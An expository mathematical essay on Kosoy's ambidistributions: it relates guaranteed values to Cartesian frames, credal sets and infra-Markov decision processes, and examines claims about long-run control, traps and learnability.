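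Randomising also makes Q curve as the payoffs change. Suppose the payoff is x if a and d are both 1, 1 if they are both 0, and 0 if they differ. The agent does best by setting a to 1 with probability 1/(x + 1), which guarantees an expected payoff of x/(x + 1). As x goes from 1 to 3 to 9, this value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. If each side could see all earlier moves, Q would instead consist of finitely many linear pieces, because we could calculate it with finitely many maxima, minima and averages. Kosoy calls an ambidistribution polytopic if finitely many maxima and minima of ordinary expected values produce it. The blind game's Q is not polytopic, because the agent needs a different probability for each x.

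### One bit and three doors

For a system with only one bit, two numbers determine Q: the value u of "the bit is 1" and the value v of "the bit is 0". Any payoff function on one bit is a constant plus a multiple of one of these statements, and every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 gives a valid Q. We can therefore draw all the ambidistributions on a bit as points in a square:

- The controllable bit is the corner (1, 1) and the adversarial bit is the corner (0, 0).
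- A bit that is always 1 is the corner (1, 0), and a bit that is always 0 is the corner (0, 1).
- Ordinary probability distributions lie on the diagonal where u + v = 1, with the fair coin in the middle.
- Points with u + v < 1 are infradistributions, and points with u + v > 1 are ultradistributions.

The quantity 1 − u − v is the index that Chandrasekher and colleagues use to measure aversion to ambiguity.

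A single bit cannot combine control with helplessness, but a variable with three outcomes can. Suppose the agent locks one of three doors, and a thief who sees which door is locked leaves through one of the others. The payoff depends on which door the thief uses. If the payoffs are 2, 5 and 9, the agent locks the door worth 2 and the thief leaves through the door worth 5. In general, Q(f) is the median of the three payoffs.

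In Garrabrant's sense, this agent controls nothing. It can ensure that the thief doesn't use a particular door, but it can't ensure that the thief does use it. Its influence is still greater than any single probability distribution could explain. For each of the three doors, the statement "the thief doesn't use this door" has a value of 1, so the values add up to 3. In every outcome, exactly two of these statements are true, so under a single distribution the three expected values would add up to 2.

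Comparing only a statement and its negation would not reveal this influence, because here their values always add up to 1. Chandrasekher and colleagues give a general test that explains why three payoffs are necessary. A preference has what they call "k-ambiguity aversion" if, whenever a mixture of k equally good acts has a constant payoff, the mixture is at least as good as each act. They prove that this holds exactly when every k sets in the family share a distribution. The agent's three options correspond to three credal sets, each ruling out one door. Any two of these sets share the distribution that makes the remaining door certain, but no distribution belongs to all three.

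### From Cartesian frames to Q

Kosoy obtains an ambidistribution from a Cartesian frame by replacing each world in the table with its payoff and taking the value of the resulting zero-sum game:

Q(f) = max over x of min over y of Σ x(a) · y(e) · f(a · e),

where x gives the probabilities of the agent's options, y gives those of the environment's options, and the sum runs over all rows a and columns e. Kosoy describes the connection with frames as a natural one to explore further.

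For a finite frame, Q determines what the agent can ensure. The agent can ensure that the world belongs to a set S exactly when the payoff that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere has value 1. If some row lies entirely inside S, the agent can play that row and get 1. Conversely, if the value is 1, the agent can randomise over rows so that the world is in S with certainty in every column. Every row it plays with positive probability must then lie entirely inside S, so the agent can ensure S by playing any one of them.

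The same argument applied to the environment, together with the minimax theorem, shows that the value is 0 exactly when some column lies entirely outside S. All other sets have values strictly between 0 and 1. The agent controls S in Garrabrant's sense if S and its complement both have value 1.

Frames contain no probabilities, but the two sides can produce the fair coin c between them. The agent secretly chooses an extra bit a′ along with a, and the opponent secretly chooses an extra bit d′ along with d. The coin c is 1 if a′ and d′ differ and 0 if they match. The frame now has four rows and four columns, and each cell contains one definite world.

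If the agent picks a′ by a private fair toss, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the opponent does, and it is independent of a and d. The agent can therefore guarantee at least the value it had with a real coin. The opponent can likewise pick d′ by a fair toss and hold the agent to at most that value. So this frame, which includes no probabilities, produces exactly the Q we calculated for the three-bit system. The construction works only if neither side sees the other's extra bit.

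### From laws to Q

Kosoy's second construction starts from an infra-Bayesian law Λ, which assigns each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

Q(f) = max over π of min over p in Λ(π) of E_p(f).

The frame gave "a equals d" a value of 1/2. If we instead describe the three-bit system by a law that puts no constraint on d, the value is 0, because policies in a law are deterministic.

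Kosoy states that this representation is faithful, meaning that we can recover the law from Q. In the three-bit system, for example, we can recover the law's credal set for a = 1. Take any payoff function f with values between 0 and 1, and subtract 1 from it in every outcome where a is 0. Setting a to 0 now yields at most 0, and setting it to 1 yields at least 0, so the agent does at least as well by setting a to 1. The value Q gives the modified function is therefore the worst-case expectation of f when a is 1. Repeating this for every f recovers the credal set.

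This recovery requires a restriction on laws, because a law can depend on choices that the agent never gets to make. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, one version of Omega puts in the million whenever the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A stricter version also requires that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Only the first version fills the box for an agent that always takes one box. But under either version, an agent can bring about the same three histories: "full, takes one", "empty, takes one" and "empty, takes both". Both laws therefore give the same Q, whose value is the highest payoff among those histories.

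### Occlusion and cramble sets

We can also describe an ambidistribution by a family of credal sets, one for each of the agent's options, as in the two-selves formula. Different families can give the same Q, because adding a useless option doesn't change Q. Kosoy identifies the useless options with a geometric relation called occlusion.

A wall B occludes two regions A₁ and A₂ on a sheet of paper if it blocks every line of sight between them, meaning that every straight line from a point in A₁ to a point in A₂ touches B. With three regions, B has to touch every triangle that has one corner in each region. The points on the paper stand for probability distributions, and the points on a line between two distributions are their mixtures. In general, B occludes A₁, …, Aₙ if, for every choice of one point from each Aᵢ, some mixture of those points belongs to B.

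For one bit, a credal set is a range of probabilities that the bit is 1. Let A₁ be the range from 0.1 to 0.2, A₂ the range from 0.7 to 0.9 and B the range from 0.4 to 0.45. B occludes A₁ and A₂ because any path from one to the other must pass through B. A bet on 1 is worth 0.7 under A₂ and only 0.4 under B, while a bet on 0 is worth 0.8 under A₁ and only 0.55 under B, so the agent would never need option B.

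If B occludes the sets Aᵢ, then for every payoff function f, the worst case in B is no higher than the best of the worst cases in the Aᵢ. This is because B contains a mixture of the distributions that are worst for f in each Aᵢ, and the mixture's expected payoff is an average of theirs, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Conversely, if B doesn't occlude the sets, we can pick one point from each Aᵢ so that B contains no mixture of them. Some flat boundary separates B from these mixtures, and a payoff function that rises across the boundary towards B has a higher worst case in B than in any Aᵢ.

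In the three-door example, the distributions over which door the thief uses form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty that the thief uses a particular door, and each side contains the distributions that rule out one door. The agent's three options are therefore the three sides. The disc that just touches all three sides occludes them, because any triangle with a corner on each side must overlap the disc. So the agent would gain nothing from a new option that let the thief choose any distribution in the disc.

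The disc also shows why Q needs to cover payoff functions and not just statements. Every statement about which door the thief uses has the same worst-case probability in the disc as in the larger set of all distributions that give no door a probability above 2/3. But if the payoffs for the three doors are 0, 1 and 2, the worst-case expected payoff is about 0.42 in the disc and 1/3 in the larger set.

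A cramble set is a family of credal sets that is not empty, contains its own limits, and includes every credal set that occludes finitely many of its members. The name combines "credal set" with "ambi". Kosoy left open whether it would be enough to consider occlusion of two members at a time. On one bit, the cramble sets for the three kinds of variable are easy to list:

| Bit | Ranges of probability in the cramble set |
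|---|---|
| adversarial | only the full range from 0 to 1 |
| fair coin | every range that contains 1/2 |
| controllable | every range |

Each member of a cramble set has a worst-case expectation, and taking the maximum of these gives an ambidistribution. Kosoy claims that every ambidistribution comes from exactly one cramble set.

### The match with the two-selves theorem

The two-selves theorem supports much of this claim, though Kosoy's note does not refer to it. Ambidistributions meet the same three conditions as the evaluations V in the economists' invariant biseparable preferences, so for a finite system, every ambidistribution has the max-min form.

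Chandrasekher and colleagues trace the mathematics to older results showing that any homogeneous function which doesn't change too abruptly is a maximum of minima of linear functions. If the function is also monotone and constant-additive, we can choose linear functions whose weights are probabilities, because monotonicity corresponds to non-negative weights and constant-additivity to weights that add up to 1.

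The theorem's largest family 𝒫*, which contains every credal set whose worst-case expectation never exceeds Q, is a cramble set. It contains its limits because a limit of such credal sets meets the same condition. It is also closed under occlusion, because if B occludes some members of 𝒫*, then for any f the worst-case expectation in B is at most the highest of theirs, which is at most Q(f), so B belongs to 𝒫* too. Every ambidistribution on a finite system therefore comes from at least one cramble set.

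It remains to prove that two different cramble sets can't give the same Q. This amounts to showing that a cramble set Φ already contains every credal set B whose worst cases never exceed Q. If the system is finite, a fairly short argument is enough:

1. Choose a small number ε. Because Φ contains its own limits, we can find finitely many members A₁, …, Aₙ that approximate all of Φ. For every payoff function with values between −1 and 1, the best of their worst cases is within ε of Q.
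2. Pick one point from each Aᵢ. Some mixture of these points must lie within ε of B, if we measure distance by adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes. Otherwise, a payoff function with values between −1 and 1 would have a worst case in B more than ε above its worst case in every Aᵢ, which contradicts step 1.
3. Let B′ contain every distribution within ε of B. By step 2, B′ occludes A₁, …, Aₙ, so B′ belongs to Φ.
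4. As ε shrinks to 0, B′ shrinks to B. Since Φ contains its own limits, B belongs to Φ.

Kosoy's definition also covers infinite systems and uses continuous payoff functions. Xia proves the theorem for payoff functions that take finitely many values, so the theorem would need adapting before it could support the claim for infinite systems.

### Ordering agents by control

Suppose two agents face systems with the same possible outcomes, and let P(f) and Q(f) be their guaranteed values for a payoff function f. The first agent has at least as much control as the second if P(f) ≥ Q(f) for every f. An agent has the least control when an opponent decides everything, so its guaranteed value is always the lowest payoff. It has the most control when it can bring about any outcome, which guarantees it the highest payoff. For a single bit, this order places the controllable bit above the fair coin,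 and the fair coin above the adversarial bit.

The order reflects changes in information. The agent in the three-bit system moves up in the order if it can see the coin before setting a, and down if the opponent can see a before setting d.

A morphism from one Cartesian frame to another also establishes the order. It translates random strategies as well as single options, and a translated strategy guarantees at least as much in the second frame as the original does in the first.

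Many pairs of agents are not comparable, for example when one controls a and the other controls d. Two different probability distributions are never comparable, because if one gives a higher expected value to f, it gives a lower one to −f. *Fuzzy posets of infrabayesian distributions* (Lynch, 2023) describes the order on infradistributions given by inclusion of credal sets, and suggests that it misses some of the structure. Inclusion either holds or doesn't, so coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.51 are treated as unrelated, just like coins with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

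We can combine two ambidistributions by taking the larger or the smaller of their values for each payoff. Taking the larger value represents an agent choosing which of the two systems to play, as in Garrabrant's sum of frames, while taking the smaller represents an opponent making that choice, as in the product of frames. These operations give the correct values even when both sides can randomise.

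In Kumar's counterexample, the values of x and y are 1 and 0 in frame C, and 0 and 1 in frame D. The larger value is 1 for both x and y, which is full control.

Economists have studied the same order in reverse, because a person who is more averse to ambiguity values uncertain acts less. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) shows that applying the maxmin rule to a set of preferences gives the least ambiguity-averse preference that is at least as averse as every member of the set. Similarly, the smaller of two ambidistributions represents the most control an agent can have without exceeding either.

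### Swapping the agent and the opponent

Kosoy defines an operation that exchanges the two sides:

Q̄(f) = −Q(−f).

The original agent can guarantee Q(−f) when it wants f to be low, so −Q(−f) is the highest f that its opponent can secure against it. Replacing Q(f) with −Q(−f) therefore swaps the agent and its opponent. In the three-bit system, this swap makes d controllable and a adversarial, and leaves the coin unchanged. The moves keep their original order, so if the opponent could see a before setting d, the new agent can too. Applying the swap twice restores Q. The swap reverses the control order, because more control for one side means less for the other. In the square of one-bit systems, it reflects every point across the diagonal of ordinary distributions.

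An ordinary distribution, such as a coin flip, stays the same under this operation because neither side controls the outcome. Kosoy uses this to show that ambidistributions do not obey all the laws of classical logic. The smaller of a coin's value and its swapped value is the coin again, whereas it would have to be the bottom element under the classical law that a statement and its negation can't both hold.

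The three-door system also stays the same. If the thief locks a door and the agent then chooses one of the other two, the thief locks the door with the highest payoff and the agent gets the middle payoff. So an ambidistribution can treat the two sides alike without being a probability distribution.

In terms of cramble sets, the swapped version of Φ contains every credal set that shares at least one distribution with each member of Φ. This is the largest family in the min-max form of the two-selves theorem. Xia defines that family by an inequality that must hold for every payoff function, while Kosoy describes it using only the overlaps between sets.

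Nakamura and Yanagita give equal weight to the max-min and min-max ways of comparing two acts, to obtain preferences that rank every pair of acts without reversals between sure payoffs. If we average Q and Q̄ in the same way, the controllable, stochastic and adversarial bits all become fair coins. The average treats both sides equally, but it removes the differences in control that Q was meant to represent.

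### Different systems with the same Q

Several mechanisms can produce a bit for which "the bit is 1" and "the bit is 0" are each worth 1/2:

- A fair coin sets the bit.
- The bit records whether a equals d in the blind game.
- A fair coin decides whether the agent or the opponent sets the bit.

If we record only the bit, all three have the same Q. Someone who wants to reduce the opponent's influence needs to know which of the three is at work, but Q doesn't contain this information. Xia describes a similar arrangement for an evaluation that gives fixed weights α and 1 − α to the worst and best cases. The pessimistic self chooses one distribution, the optimistic self chooses another, and the resulting belief is a mixture of the two with those weights. We can read this as a toss that gives the pessimistic self control with probability α.

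Recording more about the outcome can separate these mechanisms. In the blind game, for instance, Q distinguishes a from d if payoffs may depend on their individual values. But this makes the function larger, because three bits have eight outcomes and Q has to assign a value to every possible list of eight payoffs.

Q also leaves out which action secures a value. Suppose an agent can turn a light on and off with a switch, and we record only the state of the light. Q is the same whether the switch has to be up or down to turn on the light, so an agent that knew only Q would not know how to use the switch. It would also need the frame or the law that Q came from.

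If the outcomes include the action, we can recover some of this information by changing the payoffs. In the blind game, "a equals d" is worth 0.5. If we add a bonus of 0.1 whenever a is 1, the value rises to 0.55. The agent receives half the bonus on average, so it must be setting a to 1 half the time.

It is harder to recover from Q what an agent can observe, in Garrabrant's sense. Suppose that in one frame the environment sets d and the agent has only one option, so the agent trivially observes d. In a second frame, the agent has two options, 0 and 1, and the environment can either set d itself or let the agent's choice set it. Letting the agent choose never helps the environment, so every payoff has the same worst-case value in both frames, and the frames have the same Q. But the agent cannot observe d in the second frame, because one of the environment's options makes d depend on the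 agent's own choice.

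## Ambidistributions over many steps

An ambidistribution describes what an agent can guarantee in a system that runs once. Most agents act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they act in next. Kosoy's note covers this case by attaching an ambidistribution to every state of a process.

### A credal set for every action

An infra-Markov decision process, or infra-MDP, has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a set of actions. For each state s and action a, it specifies a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state. At each step, the agent sees the state and picks an action, nature picks a distribution from T(s, a), and the next state is sampled from that distribution. If every credal set contains only one distribution, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process.

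Suppose a farmer has a pump that either works or is broken:

| Today | Action | Probability that the pump works tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| works | run it fast | anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 |
| works | run it slowly | 0.8 |
| broken | repair it | anywhere from 0.5 to 1 |
| broken | leave it | 0 |

Operations researchers study the same structure under the name "robust Markov decision process". In *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille date the idea to 1973 and credit two 2005 papers with starting the modern research, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Researchers usually build a robust process by estimating probabilities, such as how often patients recover under a treatment, and then allowing a set of distributions near each estimate. An infra-Bayesian agent instead treats the whole process as one hypothesis among several, and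 may have to learn which one holds.

These problems are tractable only if nature's choices are separate enough, a condition called rectangularity. In an "sa-rectangular" process, nature's choice for one state-action pair never limits its choice for another. Every infra-MDP has this form. Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that for discounted payoffs in such a process, the agent has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

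In an "s-rectangular" process, nature's choices are separate between states but may be linked between actions. In the blind game on "a equals d", for example, nature can rule out a match for either value of a, but not for both, so randomising guarantees the agent 1/2. If we drop the link and give each action its own credal set, containing every probability of a match from 0 to 1, the value falls to 0. We can restore the value of 1/2 in an infra-MDP by adding a third action, "let a coin set a", whose credal set contains only the even chance of a match.

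Neither kind of rectangularity allows the uncertainty in one state to be linked to the uncertainty in another. If the same unknown rainfall affects the pump on working days and on broken days, a rectangular model lets nature choose a different rainfall for each, which can make the guarantee too pessimistic.

### Combining two steps

Kosoy's "ambikernel" gives each state the value of its best action:

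K(s; f) = max over a of min over p in T(s, a) of E_p(f),

where f is a payoff function on the next state. For a fixed s, this is an ambidistribution. Randomising wouldn't raise it, because nature sees the action before choosing p.

To find what the agent can guarantee in two steps, we first calculate g(s′) = K(s′; f) for every possible next state s′. We then use g as the payoff function for the first step, so the two-step value is K(s; g). As a function of f, this value still satisfies the three conditions for an ambidistribution, because applying two such functions in turn preserves them. Kosoy claims more generally that ambidistributions form a monad, a structure from category theory that ensures such steps fit together consistently.

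For the pump, the values are:

| Payoff | Pump works now, one step | Pump broken now, one step | Pump works now, two steps | Pump broken now, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if it works at the end | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 1 if it is broken at the end | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |

The 0.74, for example, comes from running the pump slowly, which gives 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5. If the pump starts out working, the one-step values of the two payoffs add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. The two-step values add up to 1.10 because the pump may break on the first day, and the farmer then decides whether to repair it.

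The ambikernel resembles Shapley's operator, but that operator adds a payoff in every round, while the ambikernel counts only the final state. Shapley's players also move without seeing each other's choices. *A unified approach to nonlinear Perron-Frobenius theory* (2021) treats Shapley's operator as an example of a "topical" function, one that is monotone and constant-additive. The ambikernel is also topical, and it is positively homogeneous because it adds no per-round payoffs.

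### A formula for long-run control

Let Kⁿ be the ambikernel applied n times, so that Kⁿ(s; f) is the value of having payoff f after n steps. Kosoy combines all dates into a discounted sum:

φ(f) = (1 − γ) · Σ γⁿ · Kⁿ(s₀; f), with n running from 0 to infinity,

where s₀ is the start state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Kosoy presents φ as the counterpart of a standard object in ordinary Markov decision processes, the set of all ways in which a policy can divide its discounted time among the states.

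Read literally, the formula does not match that object. Neither the following test nor the correction after it comes from Kosoy's note. Suppose the agent leaves the start by entering A or B, and the system then alternates between the two forever. The payoff is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. To be in A at step 1, 3 or 5, the agent should enter A. To be in A at step 2, 4 or 6, it should enter B. So Kⁿ gives the payoff a value of 1 at every date after the start, and φ gives it a value of γ. But the agent can enter only one of them:

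| Discount factor | Kosoy's formula, read literally | Actual value of entering A | Actual value of entering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| limit as γ tends to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The error arises because the formula chooses a separate policy for each date. A recursive definition makes the agent choose one policy for all dates:

V(s; f) = (1 − γ) · f(s) + γ · K(s; V),

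where V on the right-hand side serves as the payoff function for the next state. By Shapley's contraction argument, exactly one V satisfies this equation. In the example it gives

- V(A) = 1 + γ · (V(B) − 1) and V(B) = γ · V(A), so V(A) = 1/(1 + γ) and V(B) = γ/(1 + γ);
- V(start) = γ · max(V(A), V(B)) = γ/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2.

We can also see the difference between the formulas as a difference in what the two sides know. Suppose the process stops at a random date, after n steps with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ, and only the state at that date counts. The literal formula gives the value when both sides learn the date in advance, and the recursive formula gives it when a coin toss at each step decides whether to stop, so that neither side knows the date until it comes. The formulas agree if knowing the date would not change either side's choices. For instance, a farmer who wants the pump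 to work should run it slowly and repair it whatever the date, and both formulas tend to 5/7 as γ tends to 1.

If an opponent chooses between A and B instead, the literal formula gives too low a value. The opponent can avoid A at any single date, so the formula gives 0, even though the system still spends half its time in A.

*Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (T'Joens and De Bock, 2021) describes the same gap in a process without an agent. From state a, the next state may follow any distribution over a and b, while b always leads back to a. The highest probability of being in b at a single distant date is 1, but the highest expected share of time in b is 1/2, because the process can't be in b two steps in a row. T'Joens and De Bock calculate both numbers by applying the transition rule repeatedly, but for the second they add the payoff before each new application,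 as the recursive definition does.

### Does the limit exist?

Kosoy claims that φ always has a limit as γ tends to 1, meaning as the agent becomes indifferent to delay. For the formula as written, this follows from known results about topical functions. The values Kⁿ(s; f) always lie between the lowest and highest payoffs. A theorem in *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020) implies that such a sequence settles into a repeating cycle, of length at most 6 if there are four states. The discounted sum then tends to the average over one cycle.

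The recursive definition is harder to analyse because the best policy can change with γ. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that discounted values converge in every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. The values in such a game satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in γ, so they can't rise and fall infinitely often as γ approaches 1. Their result applies to infra-MDPs that have finitely many actions and whose credal sets are polytopes (shapes with finitely many corners), because nature can always choose a corner without doing worse.

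Convergence can fail if both players choose from a continuum. Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, constructs a game with four states in which each player picks a number from an interval. Two states are permanent, with payoffs of 1 and −1 in every round, and two are temporary, with the same payoffs. Vigeral starts from a finite version in which each player can stay or quit. If both quit in the good temporary state, they move to the good permanent one with probability p. If both quit in the bad temporary state, they move to the bad permanent one with probability q. The long-run value is

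(√p − √q) / (√p + √q),

which is 1/3 if p is 1 and q is 1/4, and −1/3 if we exchange the two numbers. In the interval version, these probabilities depend on the players' actions, and the best actions change as the players grow more patient. Vigeral makes the ratio of the probabilities swing back and forth forever, so the value does too. The rules are continuous throughout. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013) rules out such behaviour for games whose Shapley operator is "definable", roughly meaning that formulas too simple to oscillate infinitely often can describe it.

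In an infra-MDP with finitely many actions, only nature has a continuum of choices, and it chooses after seeing the agent's action. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the limit exists here even when the credal sets are curved. The limit equals the highest long-run average payoff the agent can guarantee, and the agent can guarantee it with a policy that takes a fixed action in each state.

| Result, for finitely many states | Agent's actions | Nature's choices | Do discounted values converge? |
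|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley and Kohlberg | finitely many | finitely many, made without seeing the action | always |
| Vigeral | an interval | an interval, without seeing the action | not always |
| Grand-Clément and colleagues | finitely many | any closed set of distributions, after seeing the action | always |

Kosoy's claim therefore holds for the recursive definition too, provided the agent has finitely many actions.

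The limit can exist even when none of nature's choices is the worst for the agent. In one example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent has only one action, and nature chooses the probability α of leaving the start state. A process that leaves moves permanently to a state worth −1 with probability at most 1 − α, and otherwise to a state worth 0. For positive α, the agent's long-run average gets worse as α shrinks, and it can be arbitrarily close to −1. But if α is 0, the process never leaves the start state, where the payoff is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst choice for the agent is α = 1/11, which gives a value of −9/11.

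If nature can't see the action, the best discounted policy may be useless in the long run. Grand-Clément and colleagues show this with a version of a game called the Big Match. In each round, nature sets d to 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and the agent either continues or stops. If it continues, it receives d for that round. If it stops, it receives 1 − d in every later round. An agent that tosses a coin at the start, and then either stops at once or continues forever, averages 1/2 whatever the probability is. But the best discounted policy uses the same stopping probability in every round, however close γ is to 1, and no such policy can guarantee a long-run average above 0. If the stopping probability is 0, the agent receives nothing when nature always sets d to 0. If it is positive, the agent is certain to stop eventually, and then receives nothing when nature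 always sets d to 1.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) proves that, in sa-rectangular processes, the best guaranteed average over N steps tends to the same limit as the discounted value. A single policy works for every start state, and its guarantee comes within any given margin of this limit after enough steps. The long-run ambidistribution therefore doesn't depend on whether we discount or average.

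Kosoy also conjectures that φ and its limit are polytopic, but this can't be true for curved credal sets. Suppose the agent's only action leads to one of three permanent states, and the distribution over these states can be any in the disc from the three-door example. The long-run value is the worst-case expectation over the disc, which no finite combination of maxima and minima reproduces. If the credal sets are polytopes and the agent has finitely many actions, the conjecture holds for the recursive definition, because each side then needs only finitely many fixed policies.

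### Processes without traps

Kosoy uses long-run control to define what it means for a process to have no traps. Let Q*(s; f) be the limit of V(s; f) as γ tends to 1. An infra-MDP is "quasicommunicating" if

Q*(s; f) ≥ Q*(s₀; f) for every state s and every payoff function f.

In other words, wherever the agent ends up, it has at least as much long-run control as it had at the start.

The pump meets this condition. A farmer who wants it to work can keep it working at least 5/7 of the time in the long run, whether it works or is broken today. At that share, breakdowns (0.2 · 5/7 per day) equal guaranteed repairs (0.5 · 2/7 per day). A farmer who wants it broken can run it until it breaks and then leave it unrepaired, for a payoff of 1 from either state. With only two states, these two payoffs determine Q*.

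The condition fails for a building with two rooms, A and B, whose doors lock behind the agent. From the hallway, "being in A" and "being in B" are each worth 1 in the long run, but once the agent is in A, "being in B" is worth 0.

The two formulas give different results for the alternating system. Under the recursive definition, every payoff function has the same long-run value from all three states, the average of its payoffs in A and B, so there is no trap. Under the literal formula, the value from the start is the larger of the two payoffs, and the value from A or B is their average. The first step therefore counts as a trap, even though entering A or B doesn't reduce the long-run payoff the agent can achieve.

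Whether a state is a trap can depend on very small probabilities. In an example from Wang and Atia, a process in a state worth 0 moves with probability ε per step to a state worth 1, where it stays forever. The long-run value is 1 for every positive ε and 0 if ε is 0. An agent that knows only that ε is at least 0.001 is therefore guaranteed a long-run value of 1, but if ε may be 0, it is guaranteed only 0. The long-run value can also be far from the discounted value for an agent that is only moderately patient. With ε = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value is about 0.09.

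*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) gives conditions under which the long-run value is the same from every state. One condition is that every ordinary Markov decision process that results from fixing nature's choices is "weakly communicating", meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under any policy. The pump and the alternating system satisfy this, but the locked rooms don't. Because the condition doesn't mention payoffs, it makes Q* the same from every state, so it is sufficient for having no traps. Kosoy's condition is weaker, since it allows some states to be better than the start if the agent can't be sure of reaching them, such as a room that nature may keep closed. If the agent could be sure of reaching a better state, the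 start would already be as good.

### Learning without traps

Traps matter most to an agent that doesn't know which process it is in. Suppose one of the two locked rooms gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, and the agent has one hypothesis for each possibility. It learns which room is better only after entering one, when it can no longer switch. If it enters A with probability p, its long-run shortfall is 1 − p under one hypothesis and p under the other, so the shortfall is at least 1/2 under one of them.

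Kosoy claims that the set of all finite quasicommunicating infra-MDPs is learnable. This means that for each γ there is a policy, the same for every process in the set, whose shortfall from the guaranteed value tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The claim extends to processes in which the agent doesn't see the state directly but can always work it out from past actions and observations.

The claim is plausible because mistakes made while exploring don't reduce what the agent can guarantee later, and a sufficiently patient agent loses little by exploring for a while. But the usual argument for ordinary processes isn't enough, because it relies on the agent estimating transition probabilities by trying the same action many times. In an infra-MDP, nature may choose one distribution while the agent explores and another afterwards. The agent has to rely on weaker evidence, giving up a hypothesis when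 it gets less than that hypothesis guarantees.

Kosoy's note states the claim without proof, and related results on learning avoid the difficulty. The regret bounds for multi-step infra-Bayesian tasks apply to episodes that return to the start after a fixed number of steps, so no mistake is permanent. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies how many samples a learner needs to find a good policy for the long-run average. It uses a "generative model", a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action the learner chooses, so the learner can find out what happens in a state, such as a locked room, without entering it.

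## How the three-way representations compare with a single world-model

A learner that allows nature to change its distribution between rounds must rely on weaker evidence than one that assumes fixed probabilities. The blind game on "a equals d" shows what the learner gains and loses by allowing such changes.

Suppose a world-model gives d an even chance of being 1. A match then has probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, which equals the value the agent can guarantee in the game. Under this model, tossing a coin to set a has the same expected payoff as always setting a to 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin. But an opponent who can predict the agent's policy, though not the coin's outcome, can reduce the payoff of always choosing 1 to zero, whereas the coin toss still has an expected payoff of 1/2.

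Learning from experience doesn't remove this weakness. Suppose the game repeats, and the agent estimates the probability that d is 1 as (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of 1s in n rounds. It plays the more probable value, or 1 if they tie. An opponent who knows this rule sets d to 0, then 1, then 0, and so on. The agent never matches d, although its model gives it at least an even chance of matching in each round.

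If there is no opponent and d is independently 1 with probability 0.9 in each round, the same learner soon settles on a = 1, and its average payoff approaches 0.9. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round, because that is the maximin policy for one round, continues to average 0.5.

An agent can also randomise and learn at the same time by using exponential weights, a standard method that makes each value of a more probable the more often it would have matched in the past. If the opponent can't see the current draw, the expected number of matches in N rounds is below that of the better fixed choice by at most √(N ln 2 / 2), which is about 19 for 1,000 rounds. One of the two fixed choices always matches in at least 500 of those rounds, so the agent can expect at least 481 matches against any such opponent, and at least 881 if d = 1 in 900 of the rounds.

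| Policy | Average payoff if d is 1 with probability 0.9 | Average payoff against an opponent who knows the policy but not the draws |
|---|---|---|
| always set a to 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| play the more frequent value so far | approaches 0.9 | 0 |
| toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| exponential weights | approaches 0.9 | approaches 0.5 |

### The least favourable prior

In statistics, the least favourable prior is the distribution that minimises the agent's best achievable payoff. For "a equals d", this is q = 1/2, where q is the probability that d is 1.

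If the agent sets a to 1 with probability p, the chance of a match is

M(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

At q = 1/2 the expected payoff is 1/2 for every p, so every policy is optimal for this least favourable prior. That includes the maximin policy, p = 1/2, but also p = 1, which earns 0 if q turns out to be 0. A policy's worst-case expected payoff is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so p = 1/2 is the only maximin policy.

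A similar argument covers every finite game. Let V be the guaranteed value. By the minimax theorem, no policy earns more than V against the least favourable prior. A maximin policy earns at least V against every prior, so against this one it earns exactly V and is optimal. A policy that is optimal against this prior need not be maximin, because it may earn less than V against another prior. MIT's lecture notes *Minimax Procedures* also call a prior least favourable to a particular policy if that policy does worst under it. For "always set a to 1", that prior is q = 0.

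The converse holds if the least favourable prior has only one optimal policy, since the maximin policy must then be that policy. For example, if the opponent can only choose q between 0.2 and 0.4, the least favourable prior is 0.4. The best response is to set a to 0, which guarantees 0.6 without randomising.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, connect this prior with entropy. They define the entropy of a distribution, for a given decision problem, as the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the distribution. If a mismatch gives a loss of 1, the entropy is min(q, 1 − q), which is highest at 1/2. They prove that, under broad conditions, the distribution with the highest entropy in a convex set has an optimal act that also minimizes the worst-case expected loss over the whole set.

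If a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome, this quantity is Shannon's entropy. A forecaster who knows only that q is between 0.6 and 0.9 should then forecast 0.6. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should reason this way, and warn that choosing distributions by maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

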